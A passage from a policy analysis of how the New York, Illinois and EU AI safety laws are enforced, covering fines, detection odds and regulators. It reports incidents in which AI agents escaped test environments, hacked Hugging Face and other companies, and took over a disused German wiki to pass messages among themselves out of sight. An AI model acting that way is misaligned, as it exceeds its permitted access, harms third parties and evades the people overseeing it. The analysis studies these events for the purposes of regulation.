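| One for each release (4) | $4 million | $10 million | $4 million |
| Five for each release (20) | $20 million | $58 million | $20 million |

In the second row's scenario, the company skips three promised tests, makes a false statement and publishes a non-compliant report with each release. If it saves two weeks per release, it gains $192 million at the low estimate, more than three times New York's maximum penalty. If the company has a one-in-four chance of paying, its expected penalty is $14.5 million.

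New York would have to prove 65 violations for a single release, at that probability, for the expected penalty to exceed the low estimate. California would have to prove more than 192. New York needs fewer because its limit is higher, but 65 violations is still implausible for two weeks of skipped tests.

If the higher limit depends on an earlier judgment, it will have no effect until a company loses its first case. That case could easily take longer than a year, by which time the company will have released several more models. The higher limit would also give companies a reason to settle without admitting a violation, since that would keep the limit on their next fine at $1 million.

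Court orders could cost a developer more than either fine. PYMNTS lists them among the RAISE Act's remedies, but the final penalty section provides only for monetary penalties. New York's Attorney General could instead use section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law, which allows a court to stop repeated or persistent illegality in business and make the company give up the resulting profits. The RAISE Act leaves such remedies in place. As in California, it would be difficult to work out how much a company earned by skipping a test.

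### The new enforcement bodies

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) will run registration and reporting from within New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Its first full-time employee is Marc Gilman, a lawyer and former head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake. Governor Hochul named him deputy director on 21 September, just over three months before the law takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November.

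A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to bring cases under the law, led by Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division. James said hiring was under way, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The unit will also handle chatbot safety, intimate images and other matters, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026), so it will spend only part of its time on frontier developers.

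Neither body had a known budget or staff total by early December. The state has also said little about how it will use them. A spokesperson declined to give specifics when asked what the state would do to companies that fail to register, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

The law makes large developers pay DIGIT's running costs in proportional shares, but does not set an amount or a formula for dividing it. If the office cost $6 million a year and six companies split it equally, each would pay $1 million, equal to the maximum fine for a first violation. This funding could matter a good deal for enforcement. California's Department of Justice said it could not absorb the cost of SB 53, whereas New York can charge the companies for DIGIT. But the Attorney General's unit is separate from DIGIT, so the charge may not help pay for lawsuits.

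A new research centre at the state university in Binghamton will test AI models independently, according to Shanklin's *New York will independently test AI models* (2026). Chip Dispatch reports that the centre has $55 million in donations and capital funding and will help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. Capital funding usually pays for buildings and equipment, so the figure is a poor guide to how many people will do the testing.

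### How the office could raise the chance of detection

If each of the four steps from detection to appeal has a 70% chance of success, a violation leads to a fine 24% of the time. If DIGIT raises the chance of success at each of the first two steps, noticing the violation and taking up the case, to 90%, the overall chance rises to 40%, and the expected penalty for a $1 million fine rises from about $240,000 to $400,000 with no change in the law. These percentages are guesses, but several of the duties in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* should raise the chance of a fine.

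- A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one occurred, compared with 15 days in California. It therefore has to report before it has finished its own investigation, while records and memories are fresh.
- Large developers must send DIGIT quarterly summaries of internal-use risks, as in California, but can follow another schedule only if the office agrees. Officials can compare these summaries with what the company publishes.
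- A company that redacts a published document must keep the full text for five years, so the evidence should still exist when a case begins.
- DIGIT can write new reporting rules without going back to the Legislature, and must consider passing the reports it receives to the Attorney General.

A deadline does little to stop a company that decides not to report. New York also defines an incident in nearly the same way as California, so OpenAI probably would not have had to report the attack on Hugging Face to New York either. DIGIT could ask for more information by rule, but a rule that redefined incidents would risk a lawsuit.

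PYMNTS expects intensive document reviews, given the department's record of aggressive cybersecurity examinations. That may be too optimistic, because the department can routinely examine the banks and insurers it licenses, but the RAISE Act gives DIGIT no express power to inspect a developer's systems or demand the redacted parts of its documents. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed second law that would require independent audits and give regulators more authority over how companies develop models.

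For now, New York will probably depend on insiders to learn about skipped tests, as California does. James's office has invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal, anonymously if they wish, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection of its own, but New York's general labour law protects people who report violations, including individual contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out. However, many of the people who know about skipped tests work in California.

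States could also learn more by pooling what companies tell them. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes sending confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Companies would then find it harder to tell different states different things, and a state with few technical staff could rely on the work of one with more.

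### Illinois

Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Its fines match New York's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's Attorney General can seek them, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) points out that the law is the first of the three to require an annual independent audit. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the duties to have a framework and an audit begin a year later. The industry group TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards,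 the Daily Herald reports. This worry is fair when auditors judge whether a safety plan is good enough, but less so when they check whether a company ran the tests it promised. An auditor who can see internal records is much more likely than an outsider to find a skipped test, although the company chooses and pays the auditor. Even so, if all three states imposed the maximum fine for 20 violations each, the total would be $136 million, less than the $192 million gain.

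### Federal efforts to override the state laws

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI and sets up a task force to challenge state laws in court. The order cannot by itself stop states from enforcing their AI laws, although StateScoop describes it as banning them from doing so. A state law stays in force until Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down. No suit by the task force against SB 53 or the RAISE Act was known by early December.

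Without an act of Congress, the federal government would need a constitutional argument, such as that New York is regulating business in other states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld a California law on pork sold in the state although most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. The RAISE Act similarly covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York.

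The duties to publish may be more vulnerable, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report on how they moderate content. That ruling does not bind federal courts in New York, and the state could argue that its law requires factual disclosures about a product's dangers, which courts allow more readily. Under the RAISE Act, if a court strikes down one part of the law, the rest remains in force, so registration and confidential reports could continue without the public ones.

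Congress could remove all these doubts but had passed nothing by early December. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The bill was still a discussion draft in mid-November. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), Senate negotiators had their own draft by September, which would also override state AI laws but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

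Supporters of overriding state laws argue that companies should not have to follow different rules in each state. A White House official told Spangler that conflicting state laws would hold back American innovation and that the most restrictive states should not set national policy. This argument is stronger against state AI laws in general than against these three. Davis Wright Tremaine considers them similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice. They still differ on reporting deadlines and audits, but a developer can meet the strictest version of each. New York's law also lets DIGIT accept reports that meet an equally strict federal standard, which would spare companies some duplicate work.

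Hochul called Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions", and James joined attorneys general from both parties in opposing federal limits on state AI laws. Their practical argument is that Congress might remove the state rules and put little in their place. One safety group similarly objected that the House draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Senate draft is harder to criticise on these grounds, because a credible federal power to block models would deter a company more than all the state fines together. A blocked release would cost the company far more than $3 million.

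### How the threat lowers the expected penalty today

Let d be the probability that Congress or a court ends a state law before a company pays for a violation. The expected penalty becomes

(1 − d) × p × F.

The value of d depends on how long cases take. If the law has a 20% chance of ending each year and three years pass between violation and payment, it has a 51% chance of surviving until payment. A $3 million fine that would otherwise have a one-in-four chance of being paid then has an expected value of about $380,000 instead of $750,000. A company can lower that further by dragging out the case. The House draft would bar states from enforcing their laws as well as making them, so it could halt a case that had already begun. Whether the state could resume that case after three years would depend on the final wording.

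This discount matters most when compliance is expensive and the fine is only just large enough. Suppose that preparing for the first Illinois audit costs $500,000, and that a company without one has a 90% chance of paying $1 million. The expected penalty of $900,000 makes the audit worthwhile. If the company thinks there is a 50% chance that Congress will override the law first, the expected penalty falls to $450,000, and it will put off hiring an auditor for as long as it can. The discount matters less for cheap duties such as registration, where $380,000 is still more than enough. It also hardly changes the incentive to skip tests, because the fines were already too small to prevent that.

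An act of Congress could end the fines in all three states at once, so a company cannot treat the three laws as independent risks. General laws would be more likely to survive, because the House draft is aimed at laws that target AI development. California is relying on general laws in its suit against OpenAI, and New York could do the same with section 63(12).

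## The EU fine of up to 3% of turnover

The American fines are fixed sums, so they matter less to developers with larger sales. The European Union's AI Act avoids this by tying the fine to turnover, a company's total annual sales. Article 101 lets the European Commission fine a provider of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task, up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

The Commission has had the power to impose this fine since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. Providers generally have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by 6 December the Commission had only asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information.

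### What Article 101 allows

The European Commission's *Article 101*, in the consolidated text of July 2026, sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit therefore applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million, and for a provider with a turnover of only €50 million, it equals 30% of a year's sales. Article 99, which sets the fines for most other violations of the Act, gives small companies the lower of its two limits, but Article 101 has no such exception. The EU can therefore be much harsher on a small developer than California, where the SB 53 fine applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

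To impose the fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a Luxembourg court confirmed Amazon's data-protection violations in March 2026 but annulled the €746 million fine, partly because the regulator had not assessed intent or negligence.

A provider can owe a fine for any of four failures:

- It breaks the relevant provisions of the Act, such as the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks.
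- It does not answer a request for information or documents, or its answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading.
- It does not carry out a measure the Commission has requested, which in serious cases can mean withdrawing a model from the market.
- It does not give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

A company that obstructs the Commission can therefore owe a fine even if it tested its model properly. The chance of detection is close to 1 for an unanswered request, and much lower for a misleading answer. Evaluations could help expose misleading answers. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a provider may have to give access to source code, model weights and everything its own employees can reach.

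The fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the violation, and it must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". Unlike Article 99, Article 101 does not mention the financial benefit from a violation, but the Commission could still argue that a fine smaller than the company's gain would not be dissuasive.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings. The company then has at least 21 days to respond in up to 50 pages, not counting evidence, and can ask to see the documents behind the findings. If the company challenges the fine, the EU Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it, although EU courts seldom increase fines.

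### From 11 days of sales to 15 hours

For a company with steady revenue, 3% of annual turnover is about 11 days of sales (0.03 × 365). The maximum fine is fewer days of current sales for a growing company, because it is based on an earlier year's turnover. If sales have grown by a factor of g since that year, the maximum is 11/g days of current sales. For a company whose sales have tripled, that is 3.7 days.

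The leading AI-only developers have grown even faster. Anthropic's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 (Dina 2026, *'We must pay Google the difference'*), and its latest run rate is $81 billion a year. OpenAI's revenue was $13 billion in 2025 (Stan 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*), and its latest run rate is $50 billion a year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about $403 billion for 2025, most of it from advertising. The table shows the largest fine that the Commission could have imposed on each company in December 2026, if group turnover counts. It uses the run rates as current sales for Anthropic and OpenAI.

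| | Turnover in 2025 | Maximum fine | Time to earn it at current sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $4.6 billion | $138 million | 15 hours |
| OpenAI | $13 billion | $390 million | Under 3 days |
| Alphabet | $403 billion | $12.1 billion | Under 11 days |

Anthropic's maximum fine will rise sharply once it is based on 2026 turnover. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), and another $16.96 billion in the third quarter. If its fourth quarter only matches October's run rate, its 2026 turnover will be about $53.5 billion and its maximum fine $1.6 billion, nearly 12 times the previous maximum. OpenAI's run rate roughly doubled between the end of 2025 and August, when it passed $40 billion, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (PYMNTS, 2026). A reasonable guess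 for its 2026 turnover is $35 billion, which would make its maximum fine about $1 billion.

Article 101 does not specify whether the "preceding" year is the one before the violation or the one before the Commission's decision. EU competition law has a similar limit, and in *Britannia Alloys v Commission* (2007) the Court of Justice held that this limit is normally based on the last full year before the decision. If the same applies here, the limit rises the longer a case against a fast-growing company takes. Suppose a company sells $10 billion in 2025, $30 billion in 2026 and $90 billion in 2027, and breaks the law late in 2026. A fine imposed that year could be at most $300 million, or 3.7 days of 2026 sales. A fine imposed in 2028 could reach $2.7 billion, or 33 days of 2026 sales.

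The gain from the violation doesn't grow in this way, because it depends mostly on sales around the time of the release. The lag in the turnover base is therefore a serious weakness only if the Commission acts within months or has to use turnover from the year before the violation. But if the company's sales collapse before the decision, the maximum fine falls too.

### Whether a parent company's sales count

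Article 101 leaves some doubt about whose turnover counts. It refers to the turnover of "providers", and the Act defines a provider as a person or body that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name, according to the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy, *Article 101*. A company's lawyers could argue that this means a single legal entity. Article 99 instead uses the word "undertaking", which in EU competition law means a whole business, however many companies it contains. The lawyers could add that legislators would have repeated that word in Article 101 if they had wanted the same result.

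The Commission has the better argument, in my view of the text's purpose, but no court has decided the question.

Counting only one entity's turnover would let a group shrink the maximum fine by placing its models in a small subsidiary. If the subsidiary had a turnover of €1 billion and the group €200 billion, the maximum would fall from €6 billion to €30 million, which would hardly deter the group. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the Court of Justice used the turnover of the whole business for data-protection fines. But that law's preamble expressly refers to the competition-law meaning of "undertaking", so the ruling does not settle the meaning of Article 101.

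Whether the Commission can count the whole group's turnover matters less for Alphabet than for a group with a separate AI subsidiary, because Google sells both the Gemini models and most of Alphabet's advertising. Even if the Commission could count only the turnover of Google and the companies it controls, the maximum fine would be based on a large amount of revenue unrelated to AI.

### How likely a fine has to be

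The table shows how likely each fine must be to deter a company of Anthropic's size, using the low, middle and high estimates of what a two-week head start is worth.

| Gain | Maximum on 2025 turnover ($138 million) | Maximum on 2026 turnover ($1.6 billion) | A tenth of the 2026 maximum ($160 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $48 million | 35% | 3% | 30% |
| $402 million | Impossible | 25% | Impossible |
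| $6.2 billion | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

"Impossible" means the probability would have to exceed 100%. At the 24% chance of a fine in the earlier four-step example, the maximum fine on 2026 turnover is slightly too small to deter a company that stands to make the middle gain. A fine of $200 million, an eighth of the maximum, would be enough to deter one that stands to make the low gain.

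Unlike California's limit, a percentage limit deters large and small developers about equally, because both the fine and the gain increase with sales. If revenue is steady, the probability of a maximum fine must be about 2% to deter the low gain and 17% to deter the middle one. If sales are now g times their base-year level, these probabilities must be g times as high. At about six times base-year sales, the probability needed to deter the middle gain reaches 100%, and beyond that the fine cannot deter it.

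A conglomerate can be fined far more. If Alphabet gained the same $402 million from a violation, the maximum fine of $12.1 billion would deter it if the chance of being fined were just over 3%. A tenth of that fine would require a chance of 33%. But the Commission may set fines well below the maximum. In competition cases, it starts from the sales connected with the violation and uses total turnover only as an upper limit. If it did the same here, Alphabet's fine could be close to that of an AI-only developer with similar AI sales.

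Besides earning Alphabet money from AI sales, a better model may stop people from leaving Google's search engine for a rival's chatbot, which would protect its advertising revenue. That gives the Commission a reason to consider more than AI revenue, although it would be difficult to prove how much advertising revenue two weeks had saved.

All these figures assume that obeying the law delays a release everywhere. A developer could release its model in the United States first and finish its European assessments two weeks later. If a quarter of its sales were in Europe, the delay there would cost about $100 million in the middle case, while the maximum fine would still depend on its worldwide sales. The probability of a fine needed to deter a violation would fall from 25% to 6% for the maximum fine on 2026 turnover. For a fine a tenth that size, it would fall to 63%. Releasing in the United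 States first would save nothing if the developer had promised to run the same tests under its American framework.

### Delay and repeated violations

The Commission has five years from a violation to impose a fine. If the violation continues, the five years begin when it stops, so a company can't avoid a fine by leaving a required assessment undone for five years. Each request for information restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years plus any time the case spends before the Court of Justice.

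Delay normally weakens a fine's deterrent effect. A company that expects to earn 15% a year on its money would value a fine due in five years at about half its amount. Until the Commission makes its decision, growth in turnover can more than offset this by raising the maximum fine. After the decision, the base year is fixed, so further growth does not raise the maximum. An appeal does not automatically suspend payment, and a company that provides a bank guarantee instead of paying usually owes interest if it loses, so it saves less by appealing than the length of the case suggests.

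Article 101 also does not define how to count the violations in one episode. In *BASF and UCB v Commission* (2007), a competition case, an EU court accepted that separate infringements could lead to separate fines, each with its own limit. If that applied to AI, a developer that skipped an assessment and then misled the Commission about it could owe up to 6% of its turnover. A developer that made four releases without proper assessments could owe up to 12%, which for Anthropic would be $6.4 billion on its estimated 2026 turnover. The company would argue that the four releases were one continuing violation, with a single limit of $1.6 billion, and that a total of 12% would be disproportionate.

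The Commission can fine a company again if the violation continues after a first fine, but it must repeat the procedure. A daily charge would put more pressure on a company that is withholding documents or access. Article 101 mentions such "periodic penalty payments" when it lists the factors for setting an amount, but it sets no rate for them and gives the Commission no express power to impose them. A developer could therefore refuse access during the weeks when its lead is most valuable and face a single fine much later.

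### The effect of the Code of Practice

The voluntary Code of Practice describes how providers can meet their duties under the Act. Most of the relevant providers have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account the company's commitments under the code, but Article 101 does not specify whether these should lower or raise the fine.

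A lower fine seems the more natural reading for a company that has mostly kept its commitments. A company that signed the code and then knowingly ignored it deserves less sympathy, and its signature would help the Commission prove that the company understood what the law required. The Commission would still have to show a violation of the Act, because breaking the code is not itself one of the four grounds for a fine.

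A discount for signing the code need not weaken deterrence. Suppose the discount lowers a company's fine by 20%, but the code's more specific commitments raise the probability of a fine from 20% to 30%. The expected penalty then rises from 20% to 24% of the original fine. If the commitments are too vague to make violations easier to prove, the discount lowers the expected penalty.

A different kind of commitment could weaken deterrence more. Under Article 93, a provider in talks with the Commission can offer to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. That may be the quickest way to make a model safer, but the company keeps whatever it gained by releasing early. If half of the cases that would have led to a fine end this way, p falls by half. The Commission can reopen a case if the company breaks its commitment, but a developer could still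 plan to skip a precaution and offer it only when asked. WSGR Data Advisor reports that the AI Office, which supervises these providers within the Commission, prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", which makes this plan more attractive.

### Whether 3% is enough

People who think the limit is high enough can point out that $1.6 billion is 1,600 times California's maximum for a single violation. For most duties to provide documents, a tiny fraction of it exceeds what a company would save by not complying. The Act's preamble (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) also describes fines as one means of enforcement among others. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if there is initial evidence of a violation and a risk of serious damage.

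The main objection is that the Commission is unlikely to fine a first offender anything near the maximum. If the chance of being fined is one in four, the Commission would have to be willing to fine Anthropic about $400 million to offset the $100 million gain from releasing in Europe two weeks early. That is a quarter of the estimated maximum for 2026, and a large fine for a skipped test that harmed nobody. If companies expect a fine of $50 million instead, the higher limit makes little difference to them.

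Even the maximum fine may be too low to deter a developer from skipping a test it expects its model to fail. The consequences of failing would be hard to confine to Europe, because customers and American officials would also ask why the developer was selling a model it had found dangerous. If the release is worth $5 billion worldwide and an honest test has a 50% chance of stopping it, skipping the test is worth $2.5 billion to the developer. A single fine of $1.6 billion could not deter that, even if the developer were certain to pay it.

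The same limit applies if a company ignores a request to withdraw a model. If a quarter of the release's value were in Europe, the company would lose $1.25 billion by obeying. The Commission would notice a refusal immediately, so the maximum fine might be enough to deter it, but half the maximum would not. If the fine were too small, the Commission would have to fine the company repeatedly, or persuade a court that each further refusal justified a larger fine than the last.

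## The EU AI Office's first inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

A fine of 3% of turnover won't deter companies that expect the Commission never to impose it. The first evidence of whether the Commission will impose fines comes from its inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations in the summer of 2026. By 6 December, the Commission had questioned both companies but had not opened formal proceedings against either.

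### Four months of questions

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public.

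The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, three days after Anthropic's disclosure and a year after the duties took effect. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU.

The European Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, described the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She did not name any recipients until October, when she confirmed that OpenAI,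 Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among them, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

By mid-October, the Commission was asking about the escapes themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews. In November, the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January, according to Stanciuc. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

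This is fairly quick for a regulator with new powers, but California was faster. It sued OpenAI 118 days after the company's announcement, while the Commission had not opened a case after 138 days.

OpenAI also reported another incident to the Commission, in which its agents took over a disused German wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another. The Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the Commission would not say when it received this report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Code of Practice gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm. Neither deadline clearly applies here, because the agents stole nothing and did no measurable damage. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, so the Office could not have relied on OpenAI's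 monitoring to learn of it.

### Dialogue before penalties

The AI Office can put increasing pressure on a company, starting informally and then using its formal powers. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes those formal powers.

1. In a technical compliance dialogue, the Office discusses a company's practices with it and suggests improvements.
2. In a request for information, it asks for documents such as test results and safety reports.
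3. If the answers are insufficient, or its panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so.
4. It can request measures, such as a new safeguard. In serious cases, it can request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. The Commission can impose a fine.

The Commission does not have to take every step before imposing a fine, because a breach of the Act is itself a ground for one. However, it seems to be starting gently. Mätzler notes that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information", and Euractiv reports that a company that ignores such a request gets a second one before it risks a fine. A developer that refuses to answer the first letter therefore loses some goodwill but little else.

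Before its powers took effect, the Office said it saw dialogue as "a first tool of choice" and would, if anything, intensify it after August. It would use its formal powers where dialogue was not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

The Office has a reason to be patient: it needs information that only the companies have. OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed it before their announcements, and they might not have done so if they had expected an immediate fine. Dialogue can also end a continuing violation sooner than a formal case. Suppose weak test security saves a developer $1 million a week. If dialogue persuades the developer to fix the problem after ten weeks, it keeps $10 million. If the violation continues through a two-year case, the developer saves $104 million and keeps $54 million even after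 a $50 million fine.

Dialogue does much less to remedy a violation that has already ended, because the company keeps what it gained. It also keeps those gains when it offers binding commitments. A company that expects only dialogue after its first violation has no penalty to deter it, and if the Office responds that way, every other developer will expect the same.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigned for active enforcement, worries about this. She told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". That period would end between November 2026 and February 2027.

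The record so far supports the patient reading. The Office went from dialogue to formal requests three weeks after it gained the power to send them, and it asked further questions when it wanted more detail. But neither company has had to spend more than staff time and legal fees. Reducing a company's penalty, without waiving it entirely, is enough to reward it for reporting itself.

### Whether the Act covers models before release

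OpenAI and Anthropic may owe no fine for the escapes, because the Act exempts much of what happens before a model goes on sale. If the exemption covers these tests, the Act imposes no fine for careless testing, regardless of how high its maximum fine is.

Küsters sets out the argument for the companies in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service. OpenAI was testing the escaped model internally and had not released it. The duties to secure a model and report serious incidents apply to providers of models already on the market.

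The Act's definitions support this reading. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) notes that the definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape during testing as putting an agent into service. He thinks the law's drafters never foresaw the problem.

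Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that a Commission official anonymously told Euronews the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

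The comparison is a good reason to have such a rule, but it doesn't show that the Act contains one. Article 2(8) depends on whether a company has released its model, so damage in Europe doesn't affect whether it applies.

The Commission has a better argument about OpenAI because at least one of the models involved was a commercial product. OpenAI used both GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model in the test, according to International Security Journal's *OpenAI and Hugging Face detail AI-driven security incident*. Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* stresses that Sol is available in Europe, so OpenAI must secure it and report serious incidents.

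OpenAI can reply that the model chiefly responsible was an internal one that it never released. It can add that the Sol in the test was not the product customers use, because OpenAI had switched off the filters against hacking. OpenAI released the full GPT-5.6 in July, the month of the attack, so the Commission may have to establish whether Sol was already on the European market when the agents broke out. In Anthropic's case, it may have to establish whether the Claude models that hacked the three companies were on sale at the time.

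The Commission can also argue that the Act is not confined to finished products. Companies must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, which only makes sense if some duties begin before release. Article 55 also requires providers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development, sale or use. Consistent with this argument, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. However, Article 55 binds providers of models on the market, so "development" may mean only the development of models that were later released there. On that reading, the Commission could act over Sol but not over the internal model.

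A further argument is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains. But the Act uses that phrase for tests deliberately run outside a laboratory. OpenAI meant to keep this test inside one, although the agent was operating in the real world when it attacked a real company.

No court has ruled on any of these arguments. The companies seem to have the stronger textual argument for a model that never went on sale, and the Commission has a reasonable case for one that did. If a court is equally likely to accept or reject the exemption, the expected penalty falls by half.

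Even if the Commission wins, its position does little about careless tests that happen to end without an escape. If an insecure test has a 2% chance of an escape that affects the EU, and such an escape has a 24% chance of leading to a fine, the company has about a 0.5% chance of being fined. A $1 billion fine, roughly the maximum for OpenAI on its estimated 2026 turnover, would then have an expected cost of only $4.8 million. That is less than the $15 million that releasing one week earlier is worth to OpenAI at the low estimate.

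The power to order a model's withdrawal doesn't fill this gap, since a company can't withdraw a model it hasn't released. The Commission could still fine either company for misleading answers to its questions, because both sell other models in Europe. The companies might object that the Commission has no authority to ask about exempt research, but refusing to answer on those grounds would be risky.

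Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report incidents from pre-release tests, through the Code of Practice, new guidance or a separate mechanism. He points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. A clear reporting rule would raise the chance of detection, though guidance can't extend the Act to activities that Article 2(8) excludes.

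### Staff, skills and money

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, a Commission official told Soares. Only some of them work on enforcement, because the Office also promotes AI. Four of its six units deal with matters such as research, innovation and health, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. The regulation and compliance unit had 34 people and the AI safety unit had 38. Touzet put the number working on enforcement at only about 35.

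Virkkunen gave a slightly higher figure for the safety unit in an earlier answer to a member of the European Parliament, saying it had more than 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Cybersecurity is the right specialism for these two inquiries. The two units together have nine times as many people as the eight that California's Department of Justice expected to need for SB 53.

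Their workload is also much larger, since they have replies from more than 30 companies to read in addition to the safety inquiries. If the Office assigned ten people each to OpenAI and Anthropic, 52 would remain in the two units for all other providers and duties. Touzet recommends concentrating on the few companies with the most capable models, which is sensible because one escaped agent can do more damage than 30 missing copyright summaries.

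The Commission has proposed another 38 posts for enforcement, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. A recruitment round for about 40 contract staff closed on 8 September, according to Forkast, though it is unclear whether these jobs overlap with the 38. Those applicants are unlikely to do much for a case that opens in December. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose AI by 2030, more than twice as many as the two units have now.

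Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office has had difficulty filling some senior posts, including the head of the safety unit and the lead scientific adviser. The Office has since appointed an adviser. Pay is an obvious obstacle, because EU institutions have fixed salary scales and can't match an AI company's offer to a sought-after engineer. Even so, the Office has hired people from Google, the University of Oxford and Britain's AI Security Institute.

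The EU doesn't publish what the 72 people in the two units cost, but at an assumed $150,000 each, the total would be $10.8 million a year. Anthropic takes in that much in about 70 minutes. The Office needs enough engineers to tell whether an answer about test security is true, though it doesn't need to match the companies' spending.

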